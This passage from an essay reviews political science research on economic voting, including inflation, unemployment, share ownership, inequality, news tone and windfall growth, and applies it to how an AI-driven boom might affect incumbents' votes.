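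The same nurse might not thank the government if prices fell. The two election models disagree about whether falling prices help or hurt the incumbent. In Hibbs's model, lower prices raise real income, so the incumbent would gain about seven points if pay stayed the same and prices fell by 2 percent a year throughout the term. Fair's model, as Hibbs describes it, uses the absolute value of inflation, so falling prices hurt the incumbent as much as rising ones. If prices fell by 2 percent a year, the incumbent would lose 1.4 points.

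Neither prediction rests on much evidence. Americans have had no long period of falling prices since the early 1930s, when output and employment also collapsed, so we can't infer from Herbert Hoover's defeat in 1932 how voters would respond to cheap goods in a boom. In Japan, consumer prices were mostly flat or falling when the Democratic Party of Japan governed between 2009 and 2012, and the party dropped from 308 seats to 57. The winner, Shinzo Abe, had promised to raise inflation to 2 percent. But Japanese wages were also weak, and the government had to deal with the tsunami and nuclear accident of 2011 and an unpopular rise in sales tax. At most, the Japanese case shows that falling prices don't protect a government when the economy is otherwise weak. AI might lower prices by making production cheaper, which is different from prices falling because people have stopped spending.

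It would also matter which prices fell. Stantcheva asked people what shapes their expectations of inflation, and 65 percent named price changes in their own recent purchases, while only 20 percent named official statistics. Fifty-nine percent said that food had gone up the most, followed by petrol, rent and utilities. AI could make software, legal advice and entertainment very cheap without much effect on those prices, and data centres may push electricity bills up. A household that spent $20 a month less on subscriptions but $60 more on electricity would not feel that prices had fallen, even if computing became cheaper on average.

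Cheap goods are most likely to help incumbents if robots lower the cost of growing food and building houses, because people would see the difference every week and real incomes would rise for almost everyone. However, the surveys covered only price increases, so they cannot show whom people would credit for lower prices.

### Jobs

Neither Fair nor Hibbs includes unemployment in his equation. Hibbs leaves it out because disposable income usually falls when unemployment rises, since people who lose their jobs lose most of their income. Bartels recounts, though, that Nixon blamed his narrow defeat in 1960 on a rise of 452,000 in the number of unemployed that October, and said that no amount of campaigning could have made up for it.

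The level of unemployment is a poor guide to who wins. It was about 7.5 percent when Carter lost heavily in 1980 and only slightly lower when Ronald Reagan won 59 percent of the two-party vote in 1984. But unemployment rose during Carter's last year and fell during the year before Reagan's re-election. Income growth differed even more. By Hibbs's measure, income shrank by 0.4 percent a year under Carter and grew by 3.9 percent a year under Reagan.

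The effect of higher unemployment on incumbents depends on their party. In *Unemployment and the Democratic Electoral Advantage*, Wright (2012) compared unemployment with votes county by county in 175 elections for governor and four for president between 1994 and 2010. Democratic candidates did better where unemployment was higher. The effect was largest when Republicans were in office, but Democrats gained even when they were in office themselves. Wright argues that voters trust Democrats more to deal with unemployment, so they turn to Democrats when it becomes the main problem. If that carries over to job losses from AI, an incumbent party with a reputation for protecting workers might do much better at the polls than its opponents would in the same position.

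There are too few unemployed people for their votes to decide most elections. If unemployment rose from 4 to 9 percent and participation stayed at 62 percent, about 3 percent of adults would lose their jobs. If a fifth of them switched from the government to the opposition and everybody voted, the government's share of the vote would fall by only 0.6 points. Mass unemployment hurts governments mainly by frightening people who still have jobs, or by persuading them that the country is in trouble. Kinder and Kiewiet likewise found in the 1970s that views of the national economy mattered much more than personal hardship.

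In an AI boom, the familiar statistics could miss some of this. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it could stay at 4 percent even if labor force participation fell to 55 percent, as Karger and colleagues' economists expect under rapid AI progress.

Disposable income could also stay steady if public payments replaced lost wages. If a designer who earned $50,000 after tax now gets the same amount from the government, Hibbs's prediction doesn't change. We can't learn much from past elections about whether she would vote as if nothing had happened, because unemployment benefits have rarely replaced a whole salary for years. She might miss the work or worry that the next government will cut the payment, or she might be delighted. Replacing lost wages in full would at least avoid the fall in income that has usually come with job losses. On Hibbs's figures, the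 incumbent party loses 3.6 points of the vote for each percentage point taken off annual income growth over a term.

### Share prices

Neither model includes share prices directly. GDP leaves out capital gains because they are changes in the value of existing assets. Disposable income leaves them out too, and it falls a little when people sell shares at a profit, because statisticians subtract the tax on the gain but don't add the gain. Share prices can therefore affect the predictions only through what people and companies do with the money. In Furman's simulation of the AI boom, for example, the rise in the stock market raised GDP.

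Research on "patrimonial voting", which Nadeau, Foucault and Lewis-Beck began in France and extended to Britain, finds that people with more assets, especially risky ones such as shares, are more likely to vote for the right. But surveys alone cannot show whether owning shares changes someone's politics, because people who already lean right may be keener to buy shares, and people with money have other reasons to prefer low taxes.

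Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, avoided this problem by giving people shares at random. About six weeks before the Israeli election of March 2015, they assigned 1,345 Jewish voters to a control group or to receive financial assets worth 200 or 400 shekels (about $50 or $100). The assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian companies and market indices. Participants had incentives to follow the price and could trade part of their holding each week. Some had to cash out before the election and others after it. Participants answered questions about politics in separate surveys that they did not connect with the investment study, so they had little reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

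In the control group, 20 percent voted for Likud, the governing party, and 25 percent supported parties that wanted to restart peace talks with the Palestinians. Among people who had been given assets, Likud's share was four to five percentage points lower, and support for the parties favoring talks was four to six points higher. Signs of the shift remained a year later, and $50 had almost as large an effect as $100.

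Israeli shares did well during the study, so Likud should have gained if people simply rewarded the government for making them richer. Jha and Shayo found little sign that greater wealth or a better mood explained the votes. Participants were not protecting their holdings either, because the effect was at least as strong among those who had already sold them by election day. They seem instead to have voted differently because of what they learned. They followed the financial news more, knew more about how the market had performed, and became more likely to think that a peace agreement would be good for the economy.

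The setting was unusual, because Israeli parties divide mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians, and Israeli share prices tend to rise when peace looks more likely. In a country without such a conflict, owning shares might move votes much less, or in another direction. Participants' views on economic policy moved slightly to the right.

A later experiment in England found a clearer move in that direction. Margalit and Shayo (2021), in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, gave a national sample substantial sums to invest in shares over six weeks. Afterwards the investors valued merit and personal responsibility more and equality less, and their policy views moved to the right. This seems to be because they became more familiar with markets and distrusted them less. The study measured values and opinions, so it does not show that anyone became more likely to re-elect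 the government.

In both experiments, owning shares changed which policies people favoured, and in Israel this worked against the incumbents. A record stock market may therefore win a president fewer votes than he or she hopes, but the industry behind the boom could still benefit. If a government gave every citizen shares in AI companies to protect their income, people might come to see a moratorium on data centres or a limit on more powerful models as a threat to their savings. Neither experiment tested this, but $50 and a few weeks of trading changed some Israelis' minds about the most divisive issue in their politics.

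## How voters respond when the gains go to a few

An AI boom could raise average income quickly while most of the gains went to people who own capital. Several studies suggest that voters who miss out on such gains don't punish the government, as they would if they voted for their own economic interests. Governments even seem to gain votes when growth goes mainly to the rich. These findings are the strongest support in the research on economic voting for the idea that voters would approve a loss of influence.

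### Votes for growth at the top

Bartels wanted to explain why Republican candidates in the United States won 51.7 percent of the votes cast for the two main parties from 1952 to 2004, even though most voters did better economically under Democratic presidents. In later work extending to 2012, Bartels compared average income growth in election years with growth for a family at the 95th percentile of income. For a given rate of average growth, the president's party did better when the richer family's income grew faster. After Bartels allowed for growth at the top, average growth made no detectable difference to the result.

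Bartels calls this class-biased economic voting. According to *The News Media and the Politics of Inequality in Advanced Democracies* (2023), the pattern holds among voters in the bottom and middle thirds of the income distribution, so it isn't simply the rich voting for themselves. Poorer voters responded to growth at the top but not to average growth. Middle-income voters responded to both, but about twice as strongly to growth at the top.

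Hicks, Jacobs and Matthews (2016), in *Inequality and Electoral Accountability*, tested whether this happens elsewhere, using the results of 200 postwar elections in 15 OECD countries and surveys of individual voters in Sweden, Britain and Canada. They held average growth constant and looked at whether its distribution affected the vote. Suppose the richest 5 percent receive a fifth of all income and average income grows by 3 percent. Everyone might gain 3 percent, or the richest 5 percent might gain 11 percent while everyone else gains 1 percent. A model that uses only the average predicts the same vote in both cases.

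Hicks and his co-authors found that governments did substantially better in the second kind of case. On average, electorates did not reward them for income growth below the top. In Sweden and Britain, low- and middle-income voters became more likely to support the incumbents as the incomes of the richest 5 percent grew faster, while growth for the other 95 percent made no difference. Canadians neither rewarded nor punished rising inequality. The Swedish result is striking because the country has a strong welfare state and a long history of parties that campaign for equality.

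However, Hicks and his co-authors also found that the bias weakens as the rich take a larger share of income. If that continued at higher levels of inequality, an AI boom could concentrate income so heavily that the electoral reward disappeared. Nobody knows how much concentration that would take, since AI could push top incomes far beyond anything these countries have experienced.

### Good news for the rich

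*Whose News?* (Jacobs, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people judge the economy partly by the news, which gets more positive when the rich do well. This is a more plausible explanation of how low-income voters respond than a wish for other people to get richer at their expense.

They collected nearly 2.5 million articles that mentioned the economy from 32 large American newspapers. They left out the business sections, which fewer people read and which concentrate on companies and share prices, and used machine learning to remove articles that were not mainly about the American economy. A program then counted words from a list of 6,016 with positive or negative associations and gave each article a score:

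*tone = (positive words − negative words) ÷ all words*

A 500-word article with 20 positive words and 10 negative words scores 0.02. Jacobs and colleagues averaged each newspaper's scores by quarter and compared the averages with income growth in each fifth of the population.

Only income growth among the richest fifth was reliably linked to more positive news. When that growth was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how much something typically varies), the tone of the news was more positive by 14 to 21 percent of a standard deviation. That is a third to a half the size of the change in a recession, which makes the tone more negative by 43 percent of a standard deviation. For the richest 1 percent alone, growth one standard deviation higher went with a tone more positive by 11 percent of a standard deviation. Income growth among the poorest two-fifths had no detectable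 link with the tone.

The tone of economic news can follow top incomes even if journalists don't favour the rich, because they report on GDP, unemployment and the stock market. Since the 1980s these have followed top incomes much more closely than ordinary ones. In the upswing from 2002 to 2007, the incomes of the richest 1 percent grew by 61.8 percent and everyone else's by 6.8 percent. When Jacobs and colleagues accounted for GDP, unemployment and share prices, the link between the tone of the news and the income share of the top 1 percent shrank by more than 60 percent. Of 2,000 articles coded by hand, hardly any mentioned inequality. Newspapers that leaned Democratic had the same bias as those that leaned Republican, which counts against the idea that conservative owners or editors cause it.

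*The News Media and the Politics of Inequality in Advanced Democracies* extends the analysis to 16 countries, using about 2 million articles published between 1977 and 2014 in one left-wing and one right-wing newspaper per country. The bias is similar, except that the tone of coverage is also somewhat linked to income growth for the middle fifth. That link is half as strong as the one for the top 1 percent, although the middle fifth contains 20 times as many people.

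Good economic news usually coincided with rising disposable incomes for the middle and upper groups, so most readers were right to think that things were improving. But in an AI boom, output and share prices could rise while pay fell, and newspapers that covered the economy in the same way would then report good times to people who were getting poorer. Rising unemployment would make the news worse, so a government might get better press if displaced workers stopped looking for jobs, because they would no longer count as unemployed.

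Neither analysis directly tests whether the news changed anyone's vote. That step relies on other research showing that news affects people's views of the economy and that those views affect their votes. The 2026 midterms also fit the theory badly, because most voters rated the economy poorly and thought it favoured the wealthy despite the good headline figures. Consumer prices, which these models leave out, probably explain much of the difference.

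### Studies that find a penalty for inequality

Linn and Nagler (2017), in *Economic Voting and Economic Inequality*, reexamined the presidential elections that Bartels used, from 1952 to 2012. They found that models based on average income fit the results as well as models that include income growth for each fifth of the population.

Sixteen elections are too few to tell whose income voters respond to, particularly since different groups' incomes tend to rise and fall together, so this result doesn't prove that voters ignore top incomes. In the data Jacobs and colleagues used, the correlation between income growth in the third and fourth fifths was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Linn and Nagler also point out that models which fit the past equally well can make different predictions when growth is uneven. In an AI boom, a forecaster would therefore have to choose between such models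 without good evidence for any of them.

Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck contradict Hicks and his co-authors more directly in *Inequality and Party Support*. They studied 318 elections in established democracies and found that growth and inequality both affect support for the government. Voters held both left-wing and right-wing incumbents to account for changes in inequality. This result surprised Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck, who had reason to expect inequality to help some parties and hurt others, because people disagree about how much governments should redistribute. Voters seem to treat inequality more like unemployment, which hardly anybody wants to see rise.

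Surveys of individual voters give some support to this. *The interplay of economic vote dimensions* also finds that rising inequality hurts incumbents on both the left and the right. *It's the economy, stupid* (Živković, 2023) used 50 election studies from 31 countries in the decade or so after the 2008 financial crisis, and found that people who wanted more redistribution often turned to left-wing opposition parties when inequality was higher. But how voters react to inequality may depend on the state of the economy. *Income inequality and election outcomes in OECD countries* finds that left-leaning parties lose votes when inequality rises in normal times, but that during the recession of 2008 and 2009, voters were more likely to support left-wing incumbents if inequality and unemployment had risen.

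One reason for the disagreement is that inequality can rise by one measure while falling by another. Between 1995 and 2007, the Gini coefficient for disposable income among working-age households in Britain fell by about 2 percent, while the share of disposable income going to the richest tenth rose by about 15 percent. (The Gini is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one household has everything.) A researcher who used the top share would conclude that voters had not punished British governments for rising inequality, even though there was no rise to punish as measured by the Gini.

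The studies also cover different periods. Many of the elections that Hicks and his co-authors studied took place when the rich had a much smaller share of income than they do now, and when inequality got less political attention than it did after the financial crisis. They found that the bias weakens when top income shares are higher, which could partly explain why later studies find a penalty.

The choice of control variables may matter most. Suppose that in a good year unemployment falls by one point, top incomes rise by 8 percent, and the government gains two points of the vote because more people have jobs. In a model that includes top incomes but not unemployment, those two points will appear to come from the rise in top incomes. Jacobs and colleagues' explanation has a similar implication, because they argue that voters like the boom they read about and don't particularly want inequality.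 An AI boom that enriched investors without creating jobs might then win the government far fewer votes than the studies of class-biased voting imply.

So the claim that voters reward inequality for its own sake is weak. More plausibly, they often fail to punish it when growth is good and they have heard little about who is getting the money. Growth is also a more dependable influence than inequality. It was the most robust predictor in the study of OECD countries, both before and after the 2008 crisis.

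### Workers who lose

National election results combine the votes of people who lost their jobs to a technology with the votes of people it made richer. Research on robots and computers can separate the two groups.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*. They could not simply look at each person's current job, because a machinist who lost his job to a robot might now drive a delivery van and appear to be safe. They therefore used characteristics such as age and education to estimate which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread. In simplified form, their measure was:

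*exposure = average automatability of the person's likely jobs × pace of robot adoption in the country*

A man with a 40 percent chance of having been a machine operator (automatability score 0.8) and a 60 percent chance of having been a shop assistant (0.3) has an average score of 0.5. If his country installs robots twice as fast as its neighbour, he is twice as exposed as a similar man there.

People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after Anelli and his co-authors accounted for other known causes, including hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. Im, Mayer and colleagues found a similar pattern in 11 countries, where the radical right took support mostly from the mainstream right. Radical-right parties promise to protect people from economic change, while most mainstream parties have been optimistic about new technology.

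These voters may not have changed their basic outlook. *Automation and political realignment* (2025) followed British workers from 1991 to 2008 and found no significant shift towards authoritarian values among those in routine jobs. If these voters mainly want economic security, a mainstream party that offered it convincingly might win them back.

In the AI scenario, such voters could vote a government out without changing AI policy. Radical-right parties campaign mostly on immigration and national identity. Polacko reports in *Why rising inequality drives anti-immigrant voting in America* that rising inequality increased anti-immigrant attitudes and Republican voting in presidential elections from 1988 to 2020. A call-centre worker who loses her job to a chatbot might vote for a party that promises deportations, and once elected, that party might buy the same chatbots for the benefits office.

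### Workers who gain

Most workers did not lose from earlier waves of computing. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, 2022) combined surveys that followed the same British workers between 1997 and 2017 with data on how much each industry invested in information technology. Workers with middle or high levels of education earned more as their industries digitised. They also became more likely to vote, to support the Conservatives, and to support whichever party was in government.

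Turnout could help incumbents further. If gains make people more likely to vote and losses make them less likely to, the winners will make up a larger share of voters than of the population.

Some voters may already have rewarded the governing party for gains from AI. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) used millions of job advertisements to compare American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. For each occupation in a county, they measured the change in the share of vacancies asking for AI skills, giving more weight to occupations that had employed more people there around 2009. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 0.1 percent of vacancies, raised the vote share of the Democrats, who held the presidency in 2024, by 3.4 percentage points.

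Antoniades and colleagues found an effect of about five points in Republican-leaning counties and two in Democratic strongholds, and they give two reasons for it. Moderate voters rewarded the incumbents for a better local job market, and the new jobs attracted educated people who already leaned Democratic. Only the first is economic voting. People who move between counties don't add votes to the national total.

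The effect is suspiciously large, though. In a county with 10,000 vacancies and 50,000 voters, 0.1 percent of vacancies is 10 advertisements, while 3.4 percent of the vote is 1,700 people. Ten extra jobs cannot have changed that many votes by themselves. The advertisements probably indicate a wider local boom, which AI may or may not have caused. Antoniades and colleagues control for robots, import competition and the pandemic, but their measure uses each county's own vacancies, so other reasons for a county's success could still affect it. The comparison shows only that Democrats, who lost the 2024 election, did better in some counties than in others.

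### What exposure to AI does to votes

European studies reach opposite conclusions about which parties workers exposed to AI support. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that people in western Europe whose occupations are more exposed to AI are less likely to support redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. These workers tend to expect AI to raise their productivity and pay, so they see less need for redistribution. By contrast, *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* finds that exposed workers in 26 European countries are more likely to support the radical right.

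The second of these studies measures "exposure" by comparing the tasks in each occupation with the capabilities described in AI patents, so a high score can mean that AI will replace a worker or make her more productive. Its survey waves began in 2016 and were mostly complete before ChatGPT came out, when few office workers had used AI. The countries studied also differ, since its 26 European countries include many with lower wages than western Europe and different party systems.

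Party loyalty complicates American comparisons. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that in a Gallup survey from the last quarter of 2025, 27.8 percent of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly, compared with 22.5 percent of Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to have jobs highly exposed to AI. If exposed workers were found to vote Democratic, the result might therefore reflect who takes these jobs rather than how AI affects their politics.

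In 2026, workers who might seem to have most to fear from AI still viewed it surprisingly favourably. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of more than 5,600 workers in four countries, finds that those who reported more exposure to AI in their own jobs were less pessimistic about its political impact. But when the question was about harm to jobs across their industry, people who value work for its own sake were more negative. These are correlations, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may notice more ways it could do their work. The findings also concern opinions about AI, not votes.

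Such workers could turn against AI if their expectations proved wrong. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* (Knotz, 2025) describes how graduates, whom researchers long saw as benefiting from technology, increasingly feel that it could replace them. Graduates vote in large numbers and have supported mainstream parties, so a government that lost them would be in much more trouble than one that lost only workers in declining industries.

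### Few winners, or shared gains

An example with invented numbers shows how these findings combine. Suppose an AI boom makes 15 percent of voters better off and 40 percent worse off. The winners become five percentage points more likely to support the government and the losers five points less likely. The other 45 percent notice no change in their own lives but hear good economic news, which makes them three points more likely to support it. The government gains 0.75 points from the winners, loses 2 from the losers and gains 1.35 from everyone else, for a net gain of 0.1 points.

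If the share of voters who lose rises to 60 percent, only 25 percent remain unaffected, and the government is 1.5 points behind. Good news helps the government most while the boom has not yet affected most people, and it helps less as more people's own experience contradicts it. If public payments then fully compensated half of the losers, and those people reacted to the news like other voters who were no worse off, the government would be ahead again by 0.9 points.

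| Winners | Losers | No worse off | Change in the government's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40% | 45% | +0.1 points |
| 15% | 60% | 25% | −1.5 points |
| 15% | 30% | 55% | +0.9 points |

Whether a government would make such payments depends partly on which studies are right. It would have an electoral reason to share the gains before inequality rose very far if Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck are right. But if Hicks and his co-authors are right, spreading the same growth more widely could lose it votes, at least until the rich had so much that the bias faded. Politicians who believed Hicks and his co-authors might focus on keeping GDP and share prices high, and pay people only when job losses became too visible to ignore.

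Payments would also have to do more than replace lost income to win the government the kind of support that Gallego and her co-authors found. The British workers who rewarded incumbents had kept their jobs, were getting better at them and earned more as a result. A former accountant whose monthly payment equals her old salary has lost no money, but she no longer has a job in which she could improve and earn more.

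## Whether governments get credit for growth they did not produce

Private companies design the leading AI models and pay for most of the data centres. For the boom to win votes for the government, people would have to credit it with growth that came mainly from elsewhere. Political scientists have found that voters have often rewarded incumbents for other windfall growth, meaning growth from outside government policy, such as an oil state's growth when oil prices rise, though less so where voters were well informed.

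### How much credit a careful voter would give

Alesina and Rosenthal worked out in 1995 what a rational voter should conclude from good growth. *Economic Voting*, a textbook chapter, sets out their model. An unexpected burst of inflation can raise output for a while, but if voters predict inflation correctly, only two things can push growth above or below its normal rate:

*growth − normal growth = competence + luck*

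Competence is the government's ability to raise growth without surprise inflation, for instance by avoiding waste in the budget. Luck is everything the government cannot control, and Alesina and Rosenthal's own examples are oil shocks and technological innovations. Voters see only the total. They want to know how much of it is competence, because some of that will last into the next year. Their best estimate is:

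*estimated competence = (growth − normal growth) × competence variance ÷ (competence variance + luck variance)*

Variance measures how widely something varies around its average. Luck typically moves growth by about one percentage point if its variance is 1, and by about three if its variance is 9.

Suppose competence and luck each have a variance of 1, and growth is 4 points above normal. Voters should attribute half of that, or 2 points, to the government's competence. If a technology boom raises the variance of luck to 9, they should attribute only one tenth, or 0.4 points. Growth would then have to be 20 points above normal for the government to earn as much credit as it did for 4 points before the boom.

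In the full model, voters first subtract any competence they already knew about. If they expected the government to add 1 point anyway, only 3 of the 4 points are news. They also allow for competence fading. If half of it lasts into the next year, voters expect the 2 points in the first case to add 1 point to that year's growth, and the 0.4 points in the second to add 0.2.

Duch and Stevenson use the same reasoning. In their model, voters give the economy the least weight when outside shocks vary much more than the effects of government competence do. The usual voting coefficients come from periods of fairly ordinary luck, so a rational electorate would give a government fewer votes for each point of AI growth than those coefficients imply.

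But technology depends on policy as well as luck. Governments approve power lines, fund research and restrict exports of advanced chips. If such decisions came to matter so much that the variance of competence also rose to 9, the fraction would return to one half. Voters would have to judge how much of the boom depended on policy, and economists would probably disagree about that too.

Alesina and Rosenthal also looked for signs of competence in American data from 1915 to 1988. If one party was better at running the economy, unexpected growth in consecutive years should have been more alike when the same party kept the presidency than when it changed hands. They found no difference. On this evidence, voters can learn little about competence from growth even in ordinary times, and a careful voter would hardly vote on the economy at all. Many people do vote on it, so either they can see competence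 that this test missed or they are rewarding governments for luck.

### Governors and the price of oil

American governors have little control over the world price of oil, so their elections are a good test of whether voters reward luck. *Are Voters Rational?* (Wolfers 2002) uses these elections to examine how well voters separate a governor's work from outside events. *Oil prices may make US voters swing* (Leigh and Wolfers 2002) describes the results, which cover every election for governor since the Second World War.

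Voters did not generally punish governors for a national downturn, because they compared their state's economy with the country's. But when oil prices rose, governors of oil-producing states tended to win re-election, while manufacturing states that depended on oil moved towards recession and voted their governors out. When oil prices fell, governors of oil-producing states tended to lose.

Wolfers found that voters make a similar mistake in states whose economies swing more than the nation's. Suppose the country grows 2 points faster than usual and such a state grows 3 points faster. A voter who subtracts the national figure credits the governor with the extra point, although the state's growth rises more than the nation's in every boom. In a recession, the state's growth falls further than the nation's, and the same voter thinks the governor is incompetent.

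An AI boom would be uneven in much the same way. Virginia has a large concentration of data centres in its north and California has many of the leading AI companies, so both states could outgrow the rest of the country under almost any governor. Comparing their growth with the national average would remove only part of the effect of luck.

Leigh and Wolfers explain the mistake by the fundamental attribution error, the habit of crediting or blaming people for events and overlooking the circumstances. They point out that company boards make the same error when they pay chief executives for good luck. Boards have far more time and money to judge a chief executive than voters have to judge a governor, so access to good information may not be enough to prevent the error.

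Ebeid and Rodden, in *Economic Geography and Economic Voting*, reach a more favorable view of voters. They find only a weak link between economic conditions and governors' votes in states that depend heavily on farming and natural resources, and a strong link elsewhere. Voters who followed the formula would behave this way, because weather and commodity prices make the governor's contribution harder to see in those states.

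Both findings could be right. Voters in an oil state may give the economy less weight when judging the governor and still give the governor some credit for the oil price, when they should give none. People in farming states have had generations to learn that a good year usually means good weather. Voters in an AI boom would have to learn quickly that they could no longer judge the government by growth as they had before.

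### Growth that arrives from abroad

Most countries don't have a leading AI company. Part of the boom would reach them as richer customers abroad bought more of their exports. In *Attribution Error in Economic Voting*, Hayes, Imai and Shelton studied how voters respond to this kind of growth, using changes of government in 72 democracies from 1990 to 2009.

Hayes and her co-authors first calculated how much growth each country could expect from its trading partners. They multiplied each partner's growth by the country's exports to it as a share of GDP, and added up the results. Suppose a country exports 20 percent of its GDP to a partner growing by 5 percent and 10 percent to one shrinking by 2 percent. Its score is 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. They then used these scores to isolate the part of each country's growth that came from its partners, and tested whether that part affected who stayed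 in office.

When events abroad lowered growth by one percentage point, the chance that a country would replace its president or prime minister rose by 8.2 points, which would raise the average chance in an election year from 58 percent to about 66 percent. On average, voters did not distinguish between growth caused by events abroad and growth produced at home.

If the effect works equally in the other direction, an AI boom abroad that added two points to a country's growth would cut its leader's risk of losing office from 58 to about 42 percent. But press freedom, education and long experience of democracy each made voters respond less to imported growth, and the error largely disappeared in the countries that scored best on these measures. *Political Control of the Economy*, a chapter of Duch and Stevenson's 2008 book, likewise suggests that voters understand how exposed their economy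 is to global events. Rich democracies may therefore give their governments little credit for an AI boom that starts elsewhere, although American voters have made the same mistake at home in their reactions to oil prices.

Latin American presidents seem to depend much more on luck. Many countries in the region export commodities and save little. They boom when commodity prices are high and when low US interest rates lead investors to seek better returns elsewhere. In *Presidential success and the world economy* (2016), Campello and Zucco find that presidents' popularity and chances of re-election in these countries depend strongly on these conditions, which presidents don't control.

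Campello and Zucco's model correctly predicted the winner of Brazil's 2014 presidential election. Marina Silva and then Aécio Neves led the polls, but Campello and Zucco expected President Dilma Rousseff to win, probably in the second round, as they recount in Good Authority's *Do Brazilian voters distinguish merit from luck?* Rousseff won the second round with 51.6 percent of the vote, though a close win in a single election is weak support for a model.

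Michelle Bachelet left office as Chile's president in 2010 with an approval rating above 80 percent, after a term of mostly high prices for copper, the country's main export. She returned in 2014, copper prices kept falling, and by 2016 her approval was below 25 percent. Copper cannot explain the whole drop, because a scandal over her family's business dealings also hurt her. Her first term was not all luck either, because her government had saved much of the copper money and spent it to soften the recession of 2009. Voters who approved of that were rewarding a good decision, but one that was possible only because of the windfall.

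In *The World Economy, Political Control, and Presidential Success*, Carlin and Hellwig dispute Campello and Zucco's explanation. They agree that the global economy affects politics in the region, but argue that its effect depends on how much control national policymakers have, not on whether a country exports commodities and saves little. If they are right, how much an AI boom affects a government's popularity could depend on how closely the government steers the industry.

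### Windfalls in the public budget

An AI boom could also bring in extra tax revenue, which a government can spend on things voters notice. Brazil's system for funding its towns lets researchers study how extra revenue affects support for incumbents.

The main federal transfer to Brazilian towns rises in steps with population. At the first step, 10,188 inhabitants, a town's coefficient in the formula goes from 0.6 to 0.8, so a few extra residents can raise the transfer by a third. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) compares towns just below these thresholds with towns just above them. These towns should be alike in most other ways, so differences in their politics probably come from the money.

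Larger transfers to towns led to more observed corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. Todesco writes in *More Transfers, More Corruption*, a summary from Bocconi University, that incumbents in the towns with more money were still more likely to win re-election, even when they took more for themselves.

Brollo and colleagues' explanation is that voters, though not foolish, do not know exactly how much money the mayor has. If a town expects services worth 10 million reais and the mayor receives 13 million, he can steal 2 million and still provide services worth 11 million, which makes him look better than average. The challengers also get worse, which gives him a further advantage.

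A national government with AI revenue could benefit from the same kind of ignorance. If voters expected modest improvements in health care and pensions, the government could deliver slightly more than that and spend the rest on things voters might have rejected, such as automated surveillance. Published accounts and independent auditors would make this harder to hide.

*Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2023) shows more generally that luck can change election results even when voters are rational, because outside events change what voters can learn about their leaders. For example, a flood can reveal that a mayor neglected the drains, and a boom can hide a governor's bad budgeting. If voters keep an incumbent unless they learn something bad, a boom that hides mistakes will help incumbents as a group.

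This makes the oil and trade studies harder to interpret, because a change in votes after a windfall doesn't prove that voters made a mistake. But it is not very reassuring about AI, because voters who reasoned perfectly could still re-elect a government whose failings the boom had hidden.

### An advantage that faded

Brazil's offshore oil produced a much larger windfall than the federal transfers. *Brazil’s Oil Boom and its Effects on Local Economies* reports that royalty payments to towns increased 27-fold in real terms, from 167 million reais in 1997 to 4.7 billion in 2008, while the main federal transfer only doubled. The money went mostly to towns that lay opposite an oil field, according to fixed lines running from the coast out to sea. Two neighbouring towns could therefore receive very different amounts for reasons that had nothing to do with their mayors.

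*Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?* (Monteiro and Ferraz, 2010) uses this rule to study how mayors spent the royalties and how the money affected local elections. Incumbents in towns that received the money had a large advantage at first, but it faded in later elections. In a summary of the research, Ferraz (2012) attributes the early victories to increased public spending. Unlike Brollo and colleagues, Monteiro and Ferraz did not find that the windfall lowered the quality of candidates.

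*Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?* finds that voters' awareness of the windfall grew over time and that local media mattered by the 2008 election. Brazilian towns vote every four years, so voters seem to have taken several elections to learn about the money.

In an AI boom, a similar delay could let a government win one or two elections on a windfall before voters stopped giving it credit. By then, people might already have lost influence that they could not easily recover. Slow learning had less permanent consequences in Brazil, because a town that re-elected a bad mayor could still remove him four years later.

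It would also be harder to learn how much influence people were losing because of the boom. A newspaper can print how much a town receives in royalties and compare it with a neighbouring town's figure. Published accounts could show voters how much revenue AI was bringing in, but not how much less the government needed their cooperation.

### A boom that many countries share

If AI raised growth everywhere, a government's reward would depend on whether voters compared their country with others. In *Benchmarking across Borders*, Kayser and Peress (2012) argue that voters do. They split each country's growth into a part shared with other countries and a part specific to that country, and found that voters held governments responsible mainly for the country-specific part. Growth relative to other countries had up to twice as much effect on the vote as national growth by itself. Kayser and Peress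 think voters can make this comparison without studying foreign statistics because the news media already make it when reporting on the economy.

Arel-Bundock, Blais and Dassonneville (2021), in *Do Voters Benchmark Economic Performance?*, argue that researchers had misread the results of such tests. The equation usually has this form:

*vote = b₁ × (home growth − growth abroad) + b₂ × growth abroad*

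A positive b₁ looks like proof that voters compare. But the same equation can be written in another way:

*vote = b₁ × home growth + (b₂ − b₁) × growth abroad*

Suppose voters ignore other countries, and each point of home growth is worth 1 point of the vote. Growth abroad must then drop out of the second version, so b₁ and b₂ both equal 1. A researcher would find a strong effect of relative growth even though no voter had compared countries. Evidence of comparison therefore requires b₂ to be clearly smaller than b₁. When Arel-Bundock and colleagues reexamined earlier studies in this way, they found only weak evidence of comparison. Kayser and Peress published a reply defending their conclusion, and the dispute remains open.

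Whether voters compare their country's growth with growth abroad would make a big difference in an AI boom. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that each percentage point of growth above the voters' standard adds 1 point to the incumbents' vote share. The standard is growth abroad for voters who compare and a fixed 2 percent for those who don't.

| Growth at home and abroad | Voters don't compare | Voters compare |
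|---|---|---|
| AI boom everywhere: 6% and 6% | +4 points | 0 points |
| AI boom only at home: 6% and 2% | +4 points | +4 points |
| Only the home country slows AI: 3% and 6% | +1 point | −3 points |
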